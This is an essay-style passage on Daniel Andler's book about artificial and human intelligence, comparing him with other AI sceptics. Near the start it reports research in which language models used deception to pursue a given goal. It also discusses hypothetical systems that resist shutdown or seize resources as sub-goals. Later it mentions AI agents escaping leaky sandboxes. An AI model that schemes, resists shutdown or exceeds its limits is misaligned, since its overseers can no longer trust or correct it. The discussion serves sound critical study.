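Andler and Khamassi argue that talk of existential risk presupposes a machine with original autonomy. They contrast such a machine with a submarine that retrieves an object from a wreck. The submarine works out its own route and movements, but an operator sent it and fixed its goal. An AI system, they write, would seem to be a real danger only if it were fully autonomous and decided, for instance, to attack humanity. They find it hard to give any substance to the idea that a machine could become fully autonomous.

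But a system can do great harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it. In a small example from the chapter, a roboticist tells a robot to move an object as fast as possible, and the robot throws it and breaks it. Huang (2026), in *AI and Human Intelligence*, the Taiwanese review that links Andler to ethnomethodology, takes a more disturbing case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). People ask a very capable AI to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles. Huang concludes that AI may get out of control without rebelling, by trying too hard to achieve human goals.

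Sub-goals make this worse. The chess robot recharges its battery because it can't play without power. For the same reason, a far more capable system might prevent people from switching it off, or acquire money and computers, since these would help with almost any goal, even if it didn't want them for their own sake. Andler and Khamassi themselves cite *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), by Meinke and colleagues, as evidence that recent models do not reliably follow the rules imposed on them. In those experiments, researchers gave language models a goal, which was therefore derived in Andler's sense, and some of the models used deception in simulated settings to pursue it.

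Andler could reply that whoever sets the goal can also take back control. The chapter includes a similar argument about malicious users: they can in principle master their creation, and the rest of us might then find a way to master them. But Andler also told Forestier that it may be impossible to guarantee control over a very complex system in advance, because its "values" are almost emergent properties, and he and Khamassi expect overpowered AI to escape our control. Given these concessions, AI's lack of original autonomy offers little protection.

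The remaining doubt is about capability. Perhaps no machine will be good enough at handling people to overcome their efforts to stop it. That may be right, but it is a prediction about performance, which experience could refute.

### Can engineers give a machine good values?

If derived goals can be dangerous, much depends on "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. Andler discusses it at length in chapter 10, and Huang gives a useful account. Unlike medical ethics, which regulates people, the ethics of AI must also make the product itself good. Andler considers "constitutional AI", the method associated with the company Anthropic, in which developers train a model on a written set of principles. He objects that even a simple principle such as avoiding bias is problematic, because bias sometimes serves justice, as in a scholarship reserved for poor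 students.

He also examines Russell's proposal of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to infer what people want from what they do, and finds difficulties there too. A more general objection underlies these. People want AI to be autonomous and also to serve their goals, but the more autonomous it is, the more likely it is to pursue goals of its own. Ait Kaikai quotes his verdict that an AI that could do no wrong in anyone's hands is a dream, or perhaps "the name of a problem, not a solution".

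The chapter with Khamassi is more hopeful. It suggests that by exploring the world and learning the effects of its actions, a robot might understand human rules better and so follow them more consistently. Engineers might also build in some rules that the machine could not change. The chapter presents this as a direction for research and accepts Russell's warning that greater autonomy brings greater risk.

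According to Huang, Andler ends the book by echoing the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. His reason is that he does not want a world increasingly unable to do without AI. Many who supported the call feared human extinction, a worry he considers exaggerated.

### The principle of moderation

Andler's own remedy is that we use AI only when the benefits, all things considered, greatly outweigh the foreseeable drawbacks and dangers, and that even then we use systems just powerful enough for the task. He distinguishes this rule from the precautionary principle and compares it to subsidiarity, the political principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot do the job.

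The book gives a stricter and a weaker version of the rule. The introduction requires benefits that greatly outweigh the costs, but the version Boisseau quotes from the end of the book requires only a positive net contribution. The makers of almost any popular product could claim that it meets the weaker version.

For school essays, the strict version of Andler's principle would require teachers to judge the use of a chatbot separately at each stage of the work. Andler told Renaissance Numérique that many people now let ChatGPT write a first draft and then improve it. He considers this a disaster for pupils, because they learn to think by writing the first draft. This use would fail even if the chatbot's draft were better, because nobody needs the essay itself and the pupil loses the practice it was meant to provide. Asking a chatbot to criticise a finished draft might pass, especially since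 Andler wants pupils to be "bilingual", able to work both with these tools and without them. Correcting the spelling doesn't require a tool as powerful as a chatbot, since an ordinary spelling checker would do.

The limit on power is the harder of the rule's two parts to apply. It suits specialised programs, because a school could choose one that only checks spelling. But a general-purpose chatbot comes with all its abilities, so a pupil who opens it to correct a few commas can also have it write the essay.

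## Reception, and comparison with other sceptics

Reviewers admired *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* and mostly summarised it. Boisseau, in the *Revue de métaphysique et de morale*, called its history of AI the fullest and most illuminating in French. She read Andler as arguing that artificial general intelligence is conceptually impossible, but did not ask whether he is right. She grants much of his thesis in her opening paragraph, where she writes that systems which play chess or hold a conversation turn out on inspection to have no intelligence at all, a claim for which a functionalist such as Giraud would want an argument.

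The reviewer for *Futuribles*, a French journal about the future, left readers to judge whether Andler had solved his enigmas and praised him mainly for making clear what the debate is about. One clarification concerns the name of the field. We use the word "crowbar" without thinking of crows, and could treat "artificial intelligence" as a single term in the same way. France Culture made a similar comparison when Andler was a guest on the radio station in the week of publication. According to IRCAM's notice of the broadcast, *Intelligence artificielle ou intelligence-artificielle ?* (2023), the programme asked whether AI is to intelligence what a *chien-assis* (a dormer window, literally a "sitting dog") is to a dog. But many researchers expect AI to become intelligent, so Andler also needs an argument against that expectation.

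Tremblay reviewed the book for education researchers in the *Revue des sciences de l'éducation*. He suggested that psychologists have divided the mind into so many specialities that AI may be the last field where anyone tries to define intelligence as a whole. He warned that the book is dense enough to lose some of his readers and advised them to keep a search engine at hand, but he thought the book could change their idea of what education is.

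The hardest question came from an interviewer, Forestier, who asked Andler to imagine a robot that develops as an organism does, with silicon in place of DNA. Andler replied that he had doubts about silicon-based life. That is a claim about chemistry, so his conceptual argument depends here on a scientific one. Forestier also illustrated Andler's fear of policy machines well with an example from John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar*, in which a company asks its supercomputer to optimise a small African country. The people there are remarkably peaceful, and the computer rejects this fact. Andler replied that this was exactly what he meant.

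Ait Kaikai, who teaches in Morocco, summarises the book at length and makes one substantial criticism, that Andler does not discuss inclusion. She asks whether AI will widen the digital divide between countries that can invest colossal sums and countries that cannot, and whether the first will end up controlling the second. Her criticism exposes a gap in his principle of moderation, though it does not affect his account of intelligence. The principle weighs benefits against harms without specifying whose they are, and a country with very few doctors might reasonably accept a medical AI system that France would reject.

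Her summary also attributes to Andler a definition of intelligence that includes solving problems and learning quickly, drawn from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. He is probably reporting this definition rather than adopting it, since his next chapters argue against such a view.

Huang makes the fullest use of the concept of a situation. He recalls an exercise by Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, in which a teacher keeps handing students' work back to them. At first the students assume the work isn't good enough and improve it, but after several rounds they decide that the teacher is making trouble for them. The teacher has done the same thing each time, but the students now understand their situation differently and act accordingly. Huang holds that AI lacks this ability to make sense of another person's response. He does not test this claim, and a chatbot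 told about the fourth rejection might well suggest that the teacher was being unreasonable.

Huang mainly objects to the translation. The Taiwanese edition renders "intelligence" with a word that he says means "wisdom", which makes the book seem to be about something else. None of these three reviewers, Boisseau, Ait Kaikai and Huang, challenges the distinction between problems and situations, although Andler's whole argument depends on it.

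### Seven kinds of doubt

Andler is easy to confuse with other critics of AI because they often reject the same predictions, though for different reasons. The best known include the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Yann LeCun, who was once a student in the office next to Andler's. In France, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create the voice assistant Siri, have written popular books against the hype.

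| | What is missing | Can engineers supply it? | Forecast | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | The skilled coping of a creature with a body | Only by building something very like us | AI based on explicit rules will stall | People will come to think like machines |
| Marcus | Combinatorial structure | Yes, by adding symbols to networks | Language models alone will not lead to AGI | Present harms call for regulation |
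| LeCun | World models and intrinsic motivation | Yes, with a new architecture | The next breakthrough will not come from language models | He has "zero concerns" about extinction |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Their case does not rest on a missing ingredient | – | High-stakes fields will take decades to adopt AI | Society should prepare as it does for other technologies |
| Ganascia | A will of its own | He sees no scientific reason to expect it | No runaway "singularity" | Alarm draws attention away from the companies |
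| Julia | Anything that deserves the name "intelligence" | Not with present methods | No car will ever drive itself everywhere | People misunderstand their tools |
| Andler | A situation, with something at stake | No, the goal is confused | No perfect substitute for people | People will trust powerful systems too much |

### What Andler changed in Dreyfus

Dreyfus discovered phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, during a year at the École normale supérieure. He took from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty the idea that most intelligent behaviour is skilled coping. A practised driver slows down for a wet bend without consulting a rule or listing facts about the road. Dreyfus argued that a program working from listed facts would need rules for picking out the relevant ones, then further rules for applying those rules, without end.

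That argument was aimed at symbolic AI. Neural networks do not work from listed facts, so Dreyfus gave a different reason for doubt in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). A network can generalise from its examples in many ways, and he thought it would generalise as we do only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a body like ours. This condition is extremely demanding, but it does describe what a machine would need to generalise as we do.

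Dreyfus explains how people cope, and Andler's more radical version adds that coping well is a matter of norms. This helps him explain why nobody can check the niece's decision about her aunt, but it helps less in ruling out Dreyfus's humanlike machine, because we could also judge that machine's conduct as better or worse. Dreyfus's weaker claim, that such a machine would have to be very like us, is easier to defend than Andler's.

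### Marcus and LeCun: an engineering gap

Andler and Khamassi name Marcus and LeCun among the few well-known researchers who still want AI research to draw on cognitive science, and say that the two agree on nothing else.

Marcus argues that thought has a structure that lets people recombine its parts. Anyone who understands "Anna taught Ben" also understands "Ben taught Anna", because the names can change places while the relation stays the same. Like Marcus, Andler sees a weakness in neural networks, which he told Forestier do not lend themselves naturally to such combinations. Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic components. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, defends this hybrid against the view that larger networks are all AI needs. But Andler also told Forestier that he does not believe anyone can model human intelligence, "for fundamental reasons",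 so adding a symbolic component would not change his mind.

Marcus and Andler draw different lessons from the same experiment. In 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023, although the method is the same. The models solved the puzzle for small stacks but failed on larger ones. Marcus concluded from these results that language models cannot replace a good conventional algorithm, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he says that later work has vindicated the Apple researchers. Andler and Khamassi cite the same paper in support of the suspicion that models only narrate their reasoning. But the puzzle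 is a problem in Andler's sense, not a situation, so a hybrid system that solved it for large stacks would still be no closer to having a situation.

LeCun wants machines that learn how the world works. In a 2022 paper that Andler and Khamassi discuss, he proposes training them with two kinds of cost. An extrinsic cost makes the machine do well at its task, and an intrinsic cost makes it explore what seems worth learning, as the bonus for new routes did in the maze. He also wants separate modules for perception, action and several kinds of memory. By exploring, the machine would build a world model, a record of what its actions usually cause, which it could use to predict the results of an action before trying it.

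Andler and Khamassi describe a robot that considers switching off all the lights in a laboratory to save energy. It predicts that this would annoy the people still at their computers, so it leaves the lights on in the occupied rooms. They add that robots with different bodies or histories will learn different world models. This brings LeCun's proposal surprisingly close to Andler's own account of an animal and its *Umwelt*, since the robot's surroundings depend on what it can perceive and do.

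Andler could object that the annoyance matters to the people and not to the robot. This fits the example, in which engineers chose the goal of saving energy and the rule of considering people's comfort. But LeCun proposes to build in motivation as well as knowledge. His proposal is the hardest of the sceptics' for Andler to dismiss, because it tries to supply both a sense of what is relevant and some reason to care.

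### Narayanan and Kapoor: how technology spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed the world. They use "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They reject both hopeful and fearful views of AI as a separate species.

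The prediction depends on distinguishing three stages that move at different speeds. In Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, a language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and diffusion begins when people use such products and change how they work. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital adopting it has to get approval, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in high-stakes fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

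A machine could therefore have every human ability and still spread slowly, and one with no situation of its own could spread quickly if employers found it good enough. Andler's thesis about intelligence neither supports this forecast nor depends on it.

Andler and Khamassi nevertheless use the essay when discussing benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. They quote Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that the easier a task is to measure with benchmarks, the less likely it is to resemble the complex, context-dependent work that professionals do. On this view, people who judge progress by benchmarks will systematically overestimate the effects of AI. Andler and Khamassi present Narayanan and Kapoor as part of a growing group who doubt that AI will completely replace human professionals.

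They then attribute to Andler alone the view that checkable tasks differ fundamentally from the functions of human intelligence, and that professional practice is only one part of those functions. He infers that human and artificial intelligence are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale could rank them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's observation does not support that inference. They describe a difference of degree in how easily work can be measured, and researchers can devise better tests. A barrister's handling of a nervous witness is hard to score, but that does not show that a machine could not do it. The observation does give Andler a good reason not to treat a machine's examination results as evidence of how it would handle situations.

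### Sceptics in France

La Vie des idées (2018) listed Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité* among the year's notable scientific works on AI, and described him as the head of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Andler had debated AI with him in the 1980s. The "singularity" is a supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves so fast that people lose control of events. Ganascia objects that people who predict it extrapolate a trend in computing power without scientific justification, and that a machine which chooses its own actions still has no will. He is criticising a forecast, which better evidence could in principle revive, whereas Andler thinks that part of what the forecasters hope for makes no sense.

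Julia's best-known book is *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). He regards AI as a box of tools, each good at its own job. Andler can sound very similar, as when he summed up AI for Renaissance Numérique in November 2024 as "One problem, one algorithm." His theory of intelligence does not depend on this formula, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s but not a language model that translates a letter and then corrects a program.

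The philosopher Alombert, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, thinks the question of whether machines can think is badly posed. She would rather ask what happens to people when they automate expression. She starts from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where a king fears that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory, and argues that people who let a chatbot write for them may lose the ability to express themselves. Andler has much the same worry about pupils and first drafts, but Alombert reaches hers without any theory of intelligence.

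She also argues that language models favour what is most probable and so eliminate whatever is original. That may be true of an ordinary chatbot's prose, but the new mathematics that language models produced in 2026 shows that it is not true in general.

### Doubt about AI and fear of it

A sceptic's view of what machines lack does not determine how much he or she fears them. LeCun believes that engineers can give machines motives of their own, yet he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that extinction does not worry him. Andler believes that engineers cannot give machines genuine autonomy, yet he worries more than LeCun about what powerful systems will do. Marcus thinks little of language models, but he signed the 2023 call for a pause and asked the US Senate for regulation, partly because unreliable systems can do harm wherever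 people rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make society more resilient to accidents and misuse of any kind.

Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for recent cases in which AI agents acted outside their limits. Sandboxes are the closed environments in which developers test such agents. A leak explains how an agent got out but not why it used the opening, which is what people who worry about control want to know.

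The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised a different fear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky adds that improving AI is also something one can test. Such testable tasks are almost exactly what Andler means by problems. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could become extremely dangerous even if it could only solve problems, which Andler concedes it can do.

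### Forecasts that events have tested

Dreyfus correctly predicted that symbolic AI would stall, but he was wrong about chess, one of his favourite examples. He said a chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, and doubted that a program could reach that level by searching through possible moves. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Marcus has a mixed record. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", though without disappearing, but more than two years later it has not flamed out. His case for hybrid systems has fared better, because much of the new mathematics combines a language model with Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs. When OpenAI released its results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) said in *Complementary remarks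 from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that they might be a real step towards AGI or might not generalise beyond fields with a checker, and complained that the company had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he also stressed that a gifted mathematician had guided the AI for months, which would have been unnecessary if AGI had arrived. This is a reasonable point about the present system, but a weaker argument about what such systems lack, since mathematicians also guide one another.

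LeCun once argued mathematically that language models could not do long pieces of reasoning. A model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 almost never. The Riemann proof, which Marcus puts at 250,000 pages, shows that a model can get back on course after an error. Models can check their work, and a program such as Lean can reject a false step.

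LeCun's wider forecast remains open. He left Meta in late 2025, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the funding of his company, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion. It adds that research from his circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind his approach but found current models brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk in Seoul, says he granted in October that they excel at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve predictable sequences. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. So Julia's forecast about cars has also held so far, though it says "never" and could still be proved wrong.

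Andler and Khamassi reported in October 2025 that some critics thought language models had reached a plateau. The models' mathematical results the following year rule that out, at least for tasks whose answers can be checked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers decades, so eighteen months can tell us little about it. Radiology fits it so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to readers adopting their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, since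 a single product should not change anyone's mind about the course of AI. By the same standard, one spectacular proof does not refute them, although a long run of such results would at least test their claim that the speed of invention matters less than the speed of adoption.

Andler's prediction about airline captains and chief executives is of the same kind. It is about jobs, will take years to test, and could be right even if his theory of intelligence is wrong.
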